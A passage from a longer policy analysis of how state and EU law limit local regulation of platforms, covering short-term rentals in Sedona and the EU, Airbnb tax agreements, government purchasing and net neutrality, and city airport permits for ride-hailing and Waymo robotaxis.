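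Arizona and the European Union both cut back local control over short-term rentals. Arizona's legislature stopped cities from banning them or writing special rules for them. EU law mostly left cities free to regulate owners but made it hard to impose duties on a platform based in another member state, which left cities regulating owners they had no reliable way to find.

### Arizona's 2016 law

Arizona's Senate Bill 1350, which took effect in January 2017, barred cities and towns from prohibiting short-term rentals or regulating them "based on their classification, use or occupancy," according to Justia's *2016 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2016). Cities could still apply health and safety rules, such as fire and building codes. They could also enforce residential rules on matters such as noise, as long as they treated all homes the same way. In 2018 the state's attorney general confirmed that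 Tempe could enforce its general noise ordinance against rentals, according to a summary in Ezel's *AZ I18-004 (R18-004)*.

When Governor Doug Ducey signed the bill requiring Arizona cities to allow short-term rentals, he wanted the state to be known as a leader in the sharing economy, and the state expected more tax revenue (Associated Press, 2016). Scottsdale rewrote its zoning code to comply. The city's *Vacation Rentals or Short-Term Rentals* notes that homeowners' associations could still enforce their private contracts. An association whose contracts already barred short-term rentals could therefore keep them out.

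Sedona had no short-term rentals when the law took effect, according to a council paper by the City of Sedona (2024), but this can only mean legal ones, since nobody had counted the rest. The city paid $20,000 for a year's use of software from STR Helper, a rental-tracking firm, but Sedona Red Rock News' *City endeavors to make sense of data surrounding short-term rentals* warned that the exact number might never be known.

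### Sedona's complaint line

In September 2020 Sedona opened a 24-hour hotline and an online form for problems with rentals, run by a contractor. The hotline agent calls the rental's emergency contact while the problem is still going on, and also calls the police about some complaints, such as noise. A city employee reviews the complaints daily and passes code violations to enforcement staff, according to the City of Sedona. The system combines an incident log with an immediate response. It needed no special power over rentals, but it did need phone numbers, which a 2019 state law had allowed cities to collect from owners.

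Sedona had emergency contacts for about 65 percent of rentals at the start and for 80 percent by February 2021. By then it had received 180 complaints, according to Visit Sedona's *Tactic B5.3*. The city could use the complaint log to identify houses that drew repeated complaints, but it could not tell whether rentals were noisier than other homes or getting worse, because it did not know how many nights guests had stayed.

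Airbnb said that fewer than 0.035 percent of its reservations in 2024, or at most one in about 2,900, led to an allegation of a party, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Proposed bill aims to restrict short-term rentals in Arizona cities* (2025). If each of the 1,440 rentals that Sedona now permits took 70 bookings a year, that rate would mean up to 35 alleged parties a year, or about one every ten days. The rate also leaves out parked cars, spilled trash and ordinary noise, which neighbors may well complain about more often. Airbnb's figure and the neighbors' complaints could therefore both be accurate.

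### The powers that came back in 2022

The legislature returned some authority to cities in stages. The 2019 law also let cities fine owners for proven violations of city codes, and it barred owners from using rentals for special events that would normally need a permit. The governor signed it after complaints about "party houses," according to Sedona.biz, so the complaints probably helped bring about the law.

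Senate Bill 1168 went further in 2022. LegiScan's *AZ SB1168* (2022) has the enacted text, and summaries from the Arizona House of Representatives and the Arizona Association of Realtors set out most of the details. Cities and counties gained these powers:

- They may require a permit or license for each rental, at a fee of up to $250. They must issue or deny it within seven business days of receiving the required information.
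- They may require owners to notify neighbors and carry liability insurance.
- They may fine an owner up to $1,000 for failing to apply for a permit, and up to $1,000 for every 30 days without contact information, after a 30-day warning.
- They may fine owners for each verified violation, meaning one that a court or hearing has finally decided. The limit is $500 or one night's rent for the first violation in 12 months, $1,000 or two nights' rent for the second, and $3,500 or three nights' rent for any more, whichever is greater in each case.
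- They may suspend a permit for up to 12 months after three verified violations within 12 months, or after a single grave one, such as a felony.

The law did not let cities limit the number of rentals or keep them out of a neighborhood. It meets the yardstick's fourth grade, authority returned, although the state returned only part of the authority it had taken.

In return, the League of Arizona Cities and Towns, which lobbies for the cities, signed an agreement with Airbnb and the travel company Expedia that barred it from lobbying for more regulation for three years. A longer promise, running to 2027, barred it from trying to repeal the 2016 law. Individual cities could still lobby. Scottsdale prepared proposals for the 2024 session and said in *Scottsdale proposals would strengthen local authority over short term rentals* that the league's 91 members supported them, which is hard to reconcile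 with the three-year moratorium. Either way, the cities had given up much of their ability to apply public pressure, one of the few means of influence that preemption had left them.

The power to suspend permits may have been less useful than it looked. Nick Ponder, a lobbyist for several cities, told the Arizona Capitol Times in 2025 that a court can take up to seven months to decide a nuisance case, so an owner could go most of a year before the first violation counted. Ponder was not sure that any city had ever revoked a license for repeated nuisances.

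The permits have been much more useful for finding rentals. Arthur (2026) reported in *Short-term rental program mid-year update for 2026* that 98 to 99 percent of Sedona's rentals had one. Arthur runs the city's program, so this is the city's own estimate. A code officer hired in July 2025 issued 50 citations for permit violations in the first few weeks. Two more citations went to properties that police had investigated for hosting weddings after calls to the hotline, and both properties stopped hosting them. Since October 2025, Sedona has also been able to suspend a permit without meeting the three-violation test if the owner gave false information that hid a building or land-use violation. The suspension lasts until the owner fixes the problem.

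None of this limited the number of rentals. They made up 17.1 percent of Sedona's housing in mid-2024, according to the City of Sedona's *An STR Permitting update* (2024), and 18.98 percent by June 2026. In the last year of that period, the number of permitted units grew by 81, or about 6 percent. Compliance was already 97 percent in 2024, so better enforcement can explain only a small part of the growth.

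The share does not show how many of these homes would otherwise house residents. About 66 percent of the owners live outside Sedona, according to ABC15's *Sedona leaders say vacation rentals are driving a housing shortage emergency*, and some of them might keep an empty second home if they stopped renting to visitors. The city council still declared a housing shortage emergency in December 2024, as Flagstaff, Cottonwood and Bisbee had already done. The resolution asked the legislature to let local governments control the number and location of rentals, according to *Vacation Rentals Change Sedona's Housing Market* (Reagor, 2025).

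Sedona has also tried paying owners to rent to local people and to accept deed restrictions on short-term rentals. By September 2026 it was considering ending both programs (Giddens, 2026, *Council & city staff talks housing strategy*). The city also lost in court after it refused a rental license to the owner of a 59-acre mobile home park, arguing that the 2016 law did not cover the park. A trial court agreed with the city, but the Court of Appeals reversed the decision in 2025. In June 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court declined to hear the city's appeal and ordered it to pay the legal fees of the Goldwater Institute, which represented the owner (Giddens, 2026, *Supreme Court declines Mobilodge appeal*).

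### Lobbying after the moratorium

When the league could lobby again, it got closer than before but still failed. House Bill 2429, sponsored by Republican Representative Selina Bliss, would have given cities another tool against problem properties. It passed the Arizona House in March 2026 but never got a Senate committee hearing, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. According to Arizona Agenda's *Airbnb amnesia*, Bliss had been trying for four years, and this was the first time both the league and Airbnb had backed her effort. Even with a company's consent, cities evidently can't regain authority if legislators are reluctant to grant it.

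The cities then changed their approach and, at the league's August 2026 conference, supported asking the legislature to put a measure on the ballot that would let cities take the question to local voters (Thorington, 2026, *Arizona cities to push a short-term rental ballot referral next session*). The town of Paradise Valley also proposed doubling the maximum permit fee to $500 and clarifying cities' right to place liens on properties with unpaid fines.

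Jeanne Kentch, the assessor of Mohave County, Arizona, asked the legislature to tax short-term rentals like hotels, which the state assesses at a higher rate than homes. "When nobody likes it, it goes in a drawer," Kentch told the Arizona Capitol Times about the bill (*Arizona cities to seek legislation limiting short-term rentals*). In 2026 Kentch reclassified rentals as commercial property without a new law, and met opposition (Thorington 2026, *Mohave County reclassifies short-term rentals to commercial, drawing opposition*). Reclassification may be the strongest measure of all, because it raises the cost of running a rental in a way that noise fines do not. It could also prompt a lawsuit over whether an assessor can make a change that the legislature declined to enact.

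### Airbnb's tax agreements

Airbnb regularly approached governments with offers on only one subject, tax. Many cities charge guests a lodging tax, a percentage of the room price that hotels collect and pass on to the city. Home-sharing hosts often did not collect it, and cities could not easily find them because Airbnb hides listing addresses on its website. Under a voluntary collection agreement, Airbnb adds the tax to the guest's bill and sends it to the city on its hosts' behalf.

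A draft tax agreement with Airbnb, prepared for the city council of Hawthorne, California (City of Hawthorne, 2026), would give the city 12 percent of the price of each taxable booking, adding $72 to a three-night stay priced at $600. Airbnb would report only citywide totals and accept liability for any underpayment. Hosts would not have to register with the tax office for these bookings.

Under the agreement, the city could audit Airbnb no more than once every 36 months, using transactions with the names removed. It could not get a host's identity from Airbnb without binding legal process, which it could begin only after completing such an audit. It could audit an individual host based on a complaint or another independent source, but not on data obtained under the agreement. A complaint line is therefore one of the few ways the city could find out who the hosts are. The city would also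 give up any claim against Airbnb for taxes on earlier bookings. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice.

Los Angeles's tax agreement with Airbnb took effect in August 2016 and had brought in over $275 million by the end of June 2023, according to *LA Collects Over $275 Million in Taxes From Airbnb Hosts* (City News Service, 2023). Worldwide, Airbnb had agreements with 275 jurisdictions by April 2017 (Reuters, 2017), and it reported in 2023 that it had collected and passed on over $7 billion in taxes since 2014 (Airbnb, 2023).

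The best-known critic is Dan Bucks, a former director of Montana's revenue department who had also run the Multistate Tax Commission, which coordinates state tax agencies. His *Airbnb Agreements with State and Local Tax Agencies* (2017) examined 12 published agreements. The American Hotel and Lodging Association, whose members compete with Airbnb, supported the work. Bucks compared the agreements with the voluntary disclosure agreements that states offer to businesses that come forward about unpaid taxes. Such a business typically pays three years of back taxes with interest, avoids penalties, and accepts normal audits from then on.

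None of the 12 Airbnb agreements required payment of back taxes. Five expressly forgave Airbnb's back taxes, and seven forgave those of its hosts or guests, who had not signed the agreements. All 12 limited the tax agency to anonymous data. Three forbade officials to discuss the agreement with the media without Airbnb's consent, and one, in Pinellas County, Florida, required the tax agency to warn Airbnb when another public body asked for information. Bucks argued that Airbnb was in effect buying secrecy with tax payments and reselling it to hosts, and that the hosts who valued the secrecy most were those running illegal hotels.

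Airbnb replied that it paid its taxes and accused the hotel industry of undercutting its work with tax authorities. *Airbnb Faces Scrutiny Over Secret Tax Deals With Cities* (Roberts, 2017) reports that a spokesperson also said the company no longer put confidentiality requirements in the agreements it proposed. The Hawthorne draft supports this, as it has no such clause and doesn't restrict talking to the media. But the reply addressed only the complaint about secret contracts. The more serious objections were to hosts' anonymity and the waiver of Airbnb's back taxes, and nine years later the draft still includes both.

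Bucks had less support for suggesting that Airbnb could keep part of the tax. The report offered no evidence that it had, only that an auditor with anonymous figures would struggle to tell. Its comparison also assumes that cities could realistically have collected the tax themselves. Some thought they could manage without Airbnb, including Cannon Beach, Oregon, which declined an agreement and left property managers responsible for paying, as iNFOnews reported. The case for accepting Airbnb's terms weakened further in 2018, when the US Supreme Court's *Wayfair* decision let states require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax. Bucks argued in a second report, released by the American Hotel & Lodging Association (2019), that cities and states no longer needed the agreements.

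By then, Arizona had written a similar bargain into law. According to Bucks, the 2016 act that stripped cities of their power over rentals also adopted anonymous tax reporting and restricted what the state could share with other tax agencies. In 2018 the state required platforms to collect the tax. Cities got the revenue but not the list of rentals that an ordinary tax system would have given them. Neighborhood groups later compared more than 70,000 rentals in Arizona in 2024 with about 5,550 tax license accounts opened that year. The comparison is weak evidence of mass evasion because the first number is a total and the second counts only new accounts.

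The tax agreements changed Airbnb's conduct, since the company took over tax collection, which hosts had neglected. But they gave governments little information, like Boston's data agreement with Uber. Los Angeles, which kept its power to regulate rentals, obtained better access to data. The city's *Platform Agreement* (2019) with Airbnb provided for a direct data connection between the company and the city.

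### The EU's country-of-origin rule

European cities had rules for owners, but platforms did not have to help enforce them. Under the EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000, an online service is regulated mainly by the member state where it is established. This country-of-origin rule lets a company serve the whole single market without obeying 27 sets of rules. Airbnb's European business is in Dublin, so Ireland is its home regulator.

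A French association of professional lodging businesses tested the rule by complaining that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the license French law required. A Paris judge referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Airbnb Ireland* on December 19, 2019. The Court first had to decide whether Airbnb was an online service. Two years earlier, it had held that Uber was a transport company because Uber set fares and had decisive influence over the drivers' service. The Court held that Airbnb's matching service was separate from the lodging, and so protected by the directive, because the company did not set rents and hosts and guests could find each other in other ways.

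A member state can still restrict such a service from another country, but only if the measure is proportionate and necessary to protect public policy, public health, public security or consumers. The state must also first ask the home country to act and, if it doesn't, notify both that country and the European Commission. France had never given notice of its licensing law, so it could not enforce the law against Airbnb.

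The ruling did not protect owners, and in 2020 the Court upheld French rules that let cities such as Paris require a permit for repeated short lets of a second home. The ruling also did not settle tax, which the directive excludes, and in 2022 the Court let the Brussels region require platforms to hand over hosts' details for its tourist tax. Airbnb's tax agreements in the United States had kept hosts anonymous, but in Europe tax became one of the few ways to identify them.

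### The Eurostat agreement and the binding regulation

In April 2019 the Court's advocate general, who advises the judges, had recommended the outcome they later adopted. Anticipating the problem, ten cities, including Amsterdam, Barcelona, Berlin and Paris, published a joint appeal to the incoming European Parliament and Commission in June. They asked for a legal duty for platforms to cooperate with registration schemes and to supply rental data for each house.

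In March 2020 the European Commission reached a voluntary agreement with Airbnb, Booking.com, Expedia and Tripadvisor. The companies would give the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, the number of nights booked and guests staying, and Eurostat would publish totals by area. Nobody could identify a host or a property from those totals.

The agreement has produced a useful series of booking figures. Guests spent 258.8 million nights in rentals booked through Airbnb, Booking or Expedia between April and June 2026, 23.9 percent more than in the same months of 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU short-term rental bookings surge by 13.1 million nights in 2026* (2026). In the first quarter, the Canary Islands and the French region of Rhône-Alpes had the most nights, with 8.8 million each. Sedona lacks this exposure data. A city could use the figures to argue that tourism is growing, but not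 to find illegal apartments, which was the purpose of the cities' appeal.

Regulation 2024/1028, which the EU adopted in April 2024 and which applies from May 20, 2026, comes much closer to what they had asked for. Where a country, region or city runs a registration scheme, it works as follows:

1. The owner declares the home online and automatically receives a registration number.
2. The owner gives the number to the platform, which must display it with the listing and make random checks.
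3. Every month the platform sends a national data hub the home's address, its number, a link to the listing, and the nights and guests booked. Small platforms report quarterly.
4. Local authorities that run a scheme can see the data for their own area. They can suspend a number after finding false information and have platforms remove the listing.

| | Airbnb tax agreement (Hawthorne draft) | Eurostat agreement | Regulation 2024/1028 |
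|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the data | City tax office | Eurostat | National hub and local authorities |
| Detail | Total receipts | Nights and guests by area | Nights and guests for each home |
| Addresses | No | No | Yes |
| Company may decline | Yes | Yes | No, where a scheme exists |

The regulation covers only data. It does not set how many rentals a city may allow, and limits on owners must still comply with other EU law. Unlike the earlier voluntary agreement with four companies, it also depends on governments building the system.

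Romania had not done so by mid-November 2026. *Noi reguli pentru Airbnb și Booking* (Grosereanu, 2026) reported that the country had issued no registration numbers in almost six months, and the economy ministry confirmed that neither the national register nor the system for exchanging data with platforms was working. For now, Romanian authorities get less from the binding scheme than from the voluntary one, which at least provides national totals. Spain started much earlier, requiring registration numbers from July 2025. That September, its government announced that it would have platforms take down more than 53,000 listings whose registrations it had revoked. The gap between the two countries suggests that the result depends heavily on each country's preparation, though it doesn't show how the other 25 are doing.

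The data has also become part of a larger dispute about local power. On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed an Affordable Housing Act with a framework for local authorities that want to restrict short-term rentals. The act would give governments more backing to do so, according to The Irish Times' *The Airbnb equation has stopped adding up for Europe* (2026). The same day, the technology trade group CCIA objected that the plan lacked enforcement and redress (Peters, *New EU Rules on Short-Term Rentals Lack Enforcement and Redress for Restrictions*, 2026). If the Parliament and member states adopt the act, European cities will have firmer legal ground for limiting rentals. Arizona's cities are still asking for a vote on the question.

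## Governments as buyers and landlords, 2018–2026

A government that loses the power to regulate a company can still be its customer or landlord. For example, a legislature may stop a city from licensing robotaxis while the city still runs the airport that a robotaxi company wants to serve. But courts have had to decide when the conditions in a purchase contract or an airport permit amount to regulation.

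### When buying becomes regulating

The market participant doctrine shields governments from federal preemption when they act as ordinary buyers or owners. The Supreme Court developed much of it in cases about the National Labor Relations Act, which leaves states little room to regulate how private employers deal with unions.

Wisconsin tried to add its own penalty for labor law violations by barring state purchasing agents from buying anything made or sold by companies on a list of violators. Companies stayed on the list for three years. In 1982 the state listed Gould Inc., an Illinois company, for violations in divisions outside Wisconsin that it no longer owned. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Wisconsin Dept. of Industry v. Gould Inc.* (1986) that federal law preempted the ban. The justices rejected Wisconsin's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers, because the ban's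 purpose and effect were to enforce federal labor law, which is a job for federal authorities.

Seven years later, in *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court unanimously approved a contract condition that affected labor relations far more directly. The Massachusetts agency in charge of cleaning up the harbor had a court-ordered project that would cost about $6.1 billion over ten years, and a strike could have delayed it badly. Its project manager negotiated an agreement with the building unions that included a promise not to strike, and the agency required every contractor on the project to sign it. The justices reasoned that a private developer with the same worries could have made the same deal. The condition covered only contractors' work on that project, whereas Wisconsin had punished Gould for conduct unrelated to its state contracts.

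*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned foreign policy. Massachusetts kept a list of companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule, and its agencies could generally buy from a listed company only if every other bid was more than 10 percent higher. Three months after the state passed its law, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The Court held that the state law interfered with the president's flexibility. It also repeated from *Gould* that a state does not escape preemption by acting through its spending.

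California's law in *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008) was milder, since it did not exclude anyone from state business. It barred employers from using state grants or program money to encourage or discourage union organizing. The majority struck down the disputed parts, noting that the legislature had openly set out to make labor policy. Employers also had to keep records showing that they had spent no state money on a campaign, and faced triple damages if they had, which could discourage them from campaigning with their own money. Still, the restriction resembled a customer's decision about what its money is for, and two justices would have upheld the disputed parts.

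A federal appeals court had turned this line of reasoning into two questions in *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), a dispute over a Texas city's towing contract. The first is whether the condition reflects the government's own interest in getting goods and services efficiently, judged by what private buyers do in similar situations. The second is whether the condition is narrow enough to suggest that the government was solving a particular problem of its own rather than promoting a general policy. A city that refuses to buy software with poor security easily passes this test, but it would probably fail if it refused to buy from any company with insecure products, even if the city would never use those products.

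Courts treat a government landlord the same way, unless it enforces its terms with criminal penalties. The Port of Los Angeles, which the city owns, required trucking companies to sign an agreement about parking and placards, and made it a crime for a terminal to admit a truck whose owner had not signed. In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the Supreme Court held that federal trucking law preempted both requirements because the port had enforced them with criminal penalties, which a private landlord cannot do. In 2017, a federal appeals court let the city's airport require companies that service airlines to reach agreements with unions to prevent strikes. The airport had put that condition in its ordinary license contract.

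The market participant doctrine does not protect a city from its own state. Courts use it to decide what Congress meant to preempt, on the assumption that Congress rarely intends to control how states spend their money. A state legislature may well intend to control how its cities spend theirs, and state law usually prevails. Michigan, for instance, barred its public bodies from requiring union agreements like the one in Boston. When unions sued, a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2013 on the ground that Michigan itself was acting as a market participant. A city restricted by its state has to find protection in state law, as Phoenix later did.

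### Net neutrality contracts

In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules had barred internet providers from blocking lawful content, slowing it down ("throttling") or speeding up some traffic in return for payment. The FCC also said it was preempting any state or local measure that would bring the rules back.

Montana's governor, Steve Bullock, responded on January 22, 2018, with an executive order about the state's own internet contracts. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, signed a similar order two days later, and the governors of New Jersey, Hawaii, Vermont and Rhode Island followed by the end of April. None of the governors claimed to regulate internet providers, which could ignore the orders if they were willing to give up state contracts.

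Montana's administration department had to write the clause into its purchasing process by March 2018. From July 1, any internet provider that wanted a new state contract had to tell its Montana customers how it managed its network. It also had to refrain from blocking, throttling and paid prioritization for every consumer in Montana, not just state offices.

That last term made the clause broad but legally weak. A state that buys internet service for its offices has an obvious interest in whether the provider slows that service, and a clause limited to state offices would resemble the Boston agreement. Montana's clause covered a provider's service to private customers, such as a rancher with a home connection, which is closer to Wisconsin's interest in Gould's factories in other states. Its defenders could answer that the state needs residents to be able to reach its websites without interference.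 That is a reasonable argument, but it would justify rules about government websites rather than about Netflix.

A government also needs an alternative supplier to have leverage as a buyer. Oregon passed a law in April 2018 that barred public bodies from contracting with internet providers that blocked or throttled traffic, but the legislature made an exception for places with only one provider. In those places, the state could not credibly threaten to switch providers, and residents had the least protection from a provider that misbehaved.

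Other states regulated directly, starting with Washington, which passed a net neutrality law in March 2018. California passed a stricter one in September. The US Justice Department sued California within hours, and the industry's trade associations followed a few days later. In October the associations also sued Vermont, which had put its contract condition into a statute as well as an executive order. They argued that the state was using its purchasing to regulate service to the public. Before the court could rule on whether a net neutrality clause counts as buying or regulating, the parties agreed to put the case on hold, and Vermont agreed not to enforce its law, while a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the FCC's repeal.

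In *Mozilla v. FCC*, decided on October 1, 2019, that court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket preemption of state law. The FCC had justified the repeal by arguing that it lacked the authority to impose such rules on broadband, and the judges held that an agency without the power to regulate a subject cannot bar states from regulating it. They left the FCC free to argue that a particular state law conflicted with federal policy.

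After *Mozilla*, the states had much less need to use contracts to require net neutrality. The Justice Department dropped its case against California in February 2021, the state began enforcing its law that March, and another appeals court refused to block the law in 2022. The FCC restored federal rules in 2024, but a third appeals court set them aside in January 2025, holding that the Communications Act does not allow the FCC to regulate broadband this way. That left no federal net neutrality rule, but California, Washington and other states kept their laws. Under the reasoning in *Mozilla*, the 2025 ruling made it harder for the FCC to preempt those laws, although Congress still could.

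It is hard to find a provider that changed its conduct because of a contract clause. The large companies said throughout that they did not block or throttle lawful content, so they gave up little by signing. Researchers at Northeastern University, including Alan Mislove, analyzed tests that volunteers ran on their phones from early 2018 to early 2019. They found that wireless carriers were slowing some video services at all hours, even when their networks were not congested. The study did not compare states with and without contract orders, so it cannot show that the orders failed, but there is no sign that they worked.

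California's law had a visible effect. In March 2021 AT&T stopped exempting certain video services, including its own HBO Max, from its customers' data limits. The company blamed the law, and ended the practice nationwide because, it said, the internet does not recognize state borders. AT&T called the law harmful and so had a motive to exaggerate its effects, but it also gave up a product.

The contract orders therefore never clearly changed company conduct, the second grade of effect. The states did regain authority, the fourth grade, by suing. Twenty-two state attorneys general were among those who challenged the FCC in *Mozilla*, and they won back the states' freedom to legislate. The question the Vermont case left open matters again for states that write conditions into their contracts for artificial intelligence.

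### Phoenix's fee and the state constitution

Governments have more bargaining power as landlords than as buyers, especially if they own an airport. An internet provider can do without one state's office contracts, but a ride-hailing or robotaxi company that cannot pick up at the airport loses some of its best trips and usually has no other airport nearby to serve.

Phoenix owns Sky Harbor International Airport, and in 2016 it began charging ride-hailing and other car services for each pickup. In December 2019 the city council raised the fee for ride-hailing companies to $4, extended it to drop-offs, and scheduled it to reach $5 by 2024 and rise at least 3 percent a year after that. The Arizona Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Brnovich v. City of Phoenix* (2020) describes the system. Companies had to track trips with a geofence, a virtual boundary that registers when a car crosses it, or with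 radio tags on the cars, and the city billed them monthly. If a company's GPS tracking failed, the city based its bill on past use. In return, ride-hailing cars got 30 percent of the terminal curb reserved for them, rising to 50 percent by 2022.

Uber and Lyft threatened to leave the airport, and a state legislator asked Arizona's attorney general, Mark Brnovich, to investigate. Under Arizona law, a single legislator's request forces an investigation of any city ordinance. Voters had amended the state constitution in 2018 to ban new taxes and "transaction-based" fees on services. According to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *AGO Will File Special Action with Arizona Supreme Court*, Brnovich concluded that Phoenix had very likely broken the ban, and he took the city to court.

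PBS's *Arizona justices uphold Phoenix airport's Uber, Lyft fees* reported that the city's lawyers compared the charge to airport restaurants' rent and airlines' landing fees. The justices agreed. They read "transaction" to mean a customer's payment for a service, and the airport charged the same amount whether or not the passenger paid for the ride. The fee was lower at train stations away from the crowded terminals, which also suggested that the city was charging for the use of its property. Brnovich objected that friends and relatives used the same curb for free. The court replied that they used it less often, made no money from it and had no space reserved for them.

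Phoenix won because Arizona's constitution lets cities engage in business as private parties do, and state law lets them own airports and charge for using them. The federal doctrine played no part. A state could take away this power by changing its own law, though some deliberately protect it, as Texas did for airports when it took over regulation of ride-hailing.

Arizona's legislature had also tried to make such cases expensive for cities by requiring a city that defended its ordinance after a finding like Brnovich's to post a bond equal to six months of its share of state revenue. The Arizona Supreme Court found the provision too incomplete to enforce because the legislature had not explained what the bond was for or when a city would lose it.

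Uber and Lyft stayed at Sky Harbor, and Phoenix received the fees and a monthly count of trips. Federal law requires the city to spend airport revenue on the airport, so the fees cannot pay for the traffic officers or fire crews who deal with the same cars downtown.

### Robotaxis at three airports

Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport was also the first airport to admit robotaxis. In 2022 Waymo began serving a station on the airport's free train, away from the terminals, according to the airport's *Phoenix Sky Harbor becomes first airport in the world*. The airport then opened the terminals to Waymo, at first only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when the roads were emptier, and from August 2024 at all hours. In *Phoenix airport becomes first to offer 24-hour AV transport* (Andrews, 2024), a spokesperson said the airport had gradually raised the share of trips that could use the terminal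 curb while it learned about the technology. The airport also limits waits at pickups to four minutes, according to Waymo's *Phoenix airport service*.

San José's airport wrote its terms into a standard attachment to its permits, San José Mineta International Airport's *Autonomous Vehicle Operators* (2023), with revisions in 2025. Operators must accept these conditions, among others:

- They send the airport real-time data whenever a car enters or leaves the geofence, picks up or drops off. Monthly reports give the time, the GPS coordinates and the car's license plate or another unique identifier for each event.
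- They pay a fee per trip. If the tracking misses trips, the airport bills an average day's worth, and it can audit the operator's records.
- Cars may wait no more than ten minutes at a pickup point, and may not park on airport property between trips without approval or circle its roads while idle.
- Someone must answer the phone at any hour. If an incident needs a person on site, the operator must get one there within an hour.
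- The operator pays for any towing that the airport has to arrange.

These terms cover stopped cars like those Austin's fire crews struggled to get moved, and the coordinates are far more precise than the ZIP areas Boston got from Uber. Airports can demand this data because they can refuse companies access. But the data stops at the airport's boundary, so it covers only one end of each trip and would not show a blocked fire station across town.

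San José gave Waymo its permit in September 2025. Waymo's employees rode first, according to San José Mineta International Airport (2025), and the public could ride from November. San Francisco International Airport, which is city-owned, moved more slowly. Waymo had sought access for two years before the airport let it start mapping the roads on March 14, 2025, Mission Local reported. According to City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Gives Waymo Green Light to Map Roadways* (2025), that first permit ran for a month, with an option for 30 more days, and allowed two cars at a time and no passengers from the public. Waymo agreed to provide tracking data through the airport's geofence.

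The second permit, in September 2025, had three phases: tests with a specialist behind the wheel, driverless rides for Waymo and airport staff, and then rides for paying customers. It also came with reporting requirements, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO*. The last phase began on January 29, 2026, for selected customers. San Francisco International Airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026) listed the Rental Car Center, a train ride from the terminals, as the pickup point.

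The city had this much control at the airport even though it had lost its fight at the CPUC over Waymo's service on its own streets. Waymo needed the airport's permit as well as the state's license, and it notified the CPUC that its airport service would follow that permit (Waymo, 2025). The airport's grade is a solid second because Waymo ran its service where and when the airport allowed. The airport probably did not change how the cars drive.

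The mapping permit also banned the use of driverless vehicles to move commercial goods on airport property. According to Mission Local, the city needed the ban to keep the Teamsters union, which represents delivery drivers, from fighting the deal. The union had backed a state bill to require a driver in heavy vehicles, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. San Francisco gave the union a similar protection by contract, but only on airport property.

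Of the airport terms described here, this ban would be the hardest to defend under the two questions from *Cardinal Towing*. A landlord can restrict what tenants do on its land, and an airport might have safety reasons to keep driverless trucks off its roads. But if the aim was to protect delivery jobs, the ban serves a general policy, and federal law preempts much state and local regulation of trucking. No court has reviewed the ban because Waymo, which wanted to carry passengers, accepted it.

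### Trading depot approvals for data

Most cities have no airport permit to offer, but nearly all control land use, so they can try NACTO's suggestion of trading depot approvals for data. NACTO also warns that depots can add local traffic and nighttime noise, so cities should check in advance whether their zoning codes cover depots.

The trade is especially hard to make in California, which wants more charging stations and limits how cities review them. According to a summary the Los Angeles Department of City Planning (2026) wrote for its city council, a city may require a special permit for a charging station only if it finds, on substantial evidence, that the station could harm public health or safety. Any conditions must address that harm at the lowest possible cost.

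A demand for citywide trip data would probably fail this test, because knowing where passengers travel doesn't help a depot's neighbors. A request for the number of cars entering the site each hour of the night would be more likely to pass. The rules concern charging, so a city may have more freedom to set conditions on cleaning and repairs. In other states, a city's bargaining position depends on whether the zoning code gives officials discretion. If the code already allows a depot on a site, the company can build one without offering the city anything.

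### Santa Monica against Waymo

Santa Monica, a city next to Los Angeles, had little left to bargain with after it approved two vehicle-charging lots. In October 2023 it gave permits to Voltera Power, a charging company, for lots at 1222 and 1310 Broadway. The permits described a facility for a private fleet of autonomous vehicles, open 24 hours, with light cleaning on site. Waymo started using the lots in November 2024, and residents started complaining.

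Neighbors described as many as 85 beeps in a row from reversing Waymo cars, and flashing lights that made the block a "mini-Las Vegas." On one night in November 2025, cars filled the length of an alley and attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them. By Waymo's count, the city's 311 line had received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people since early 2025. (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*)

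Fifteen people is a small number, but that and the lack of exposure data matter less in a nuisance case. Public nuisance law lets a city act against a use of land that unreasonably interferes with the neighbors' health or comfort, so the city has to show how the neighbors are affected, but not how often per mile driven. The same law covers bars and bakeries as well as robotaxi depots, and the state's control over driverless cars does not obviously displace it.

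On November 18, 2025, the city council voted 6–0 to demand an end to operations between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo kept operating. The two sides negotiated, and on December 10 the city sent ten demands, including turning off exterior lights during charging and admitting one car at a time. Another would have kept the cars from circulating at night within half a mile of the lots. That demand went well beyond land use because it would have controlled where licensed cars drive on public streets, which California leaves to the state.

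Waymo sued in mid-December, asking the court to declare its overnight work lawful, and the city sued Waymo a week later. The company's case looked fairly strong. Santa Monica had approved 24-hour charging, had never cited Waymo for a violation and, according to the complaint, had confirmed in September that charging could continue overnight. Waymo also relied on the state law that protects charging stations. It said it had cut the reversing noise by more than 90 percent after consulting federal regulators, stopped vacuuming cars at night and changed its software to reduce queues. It blamed about 15 percent of the congestion on one resident who, it alleged, blocked the entrances and harassed staff.

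To show how much the public relied on its service, Waymo also disclosed in the lawsuit that over 50,000 rides had begun or ended in Santa Monica in November 2025. Preempted cities usually struggle to get such figures.

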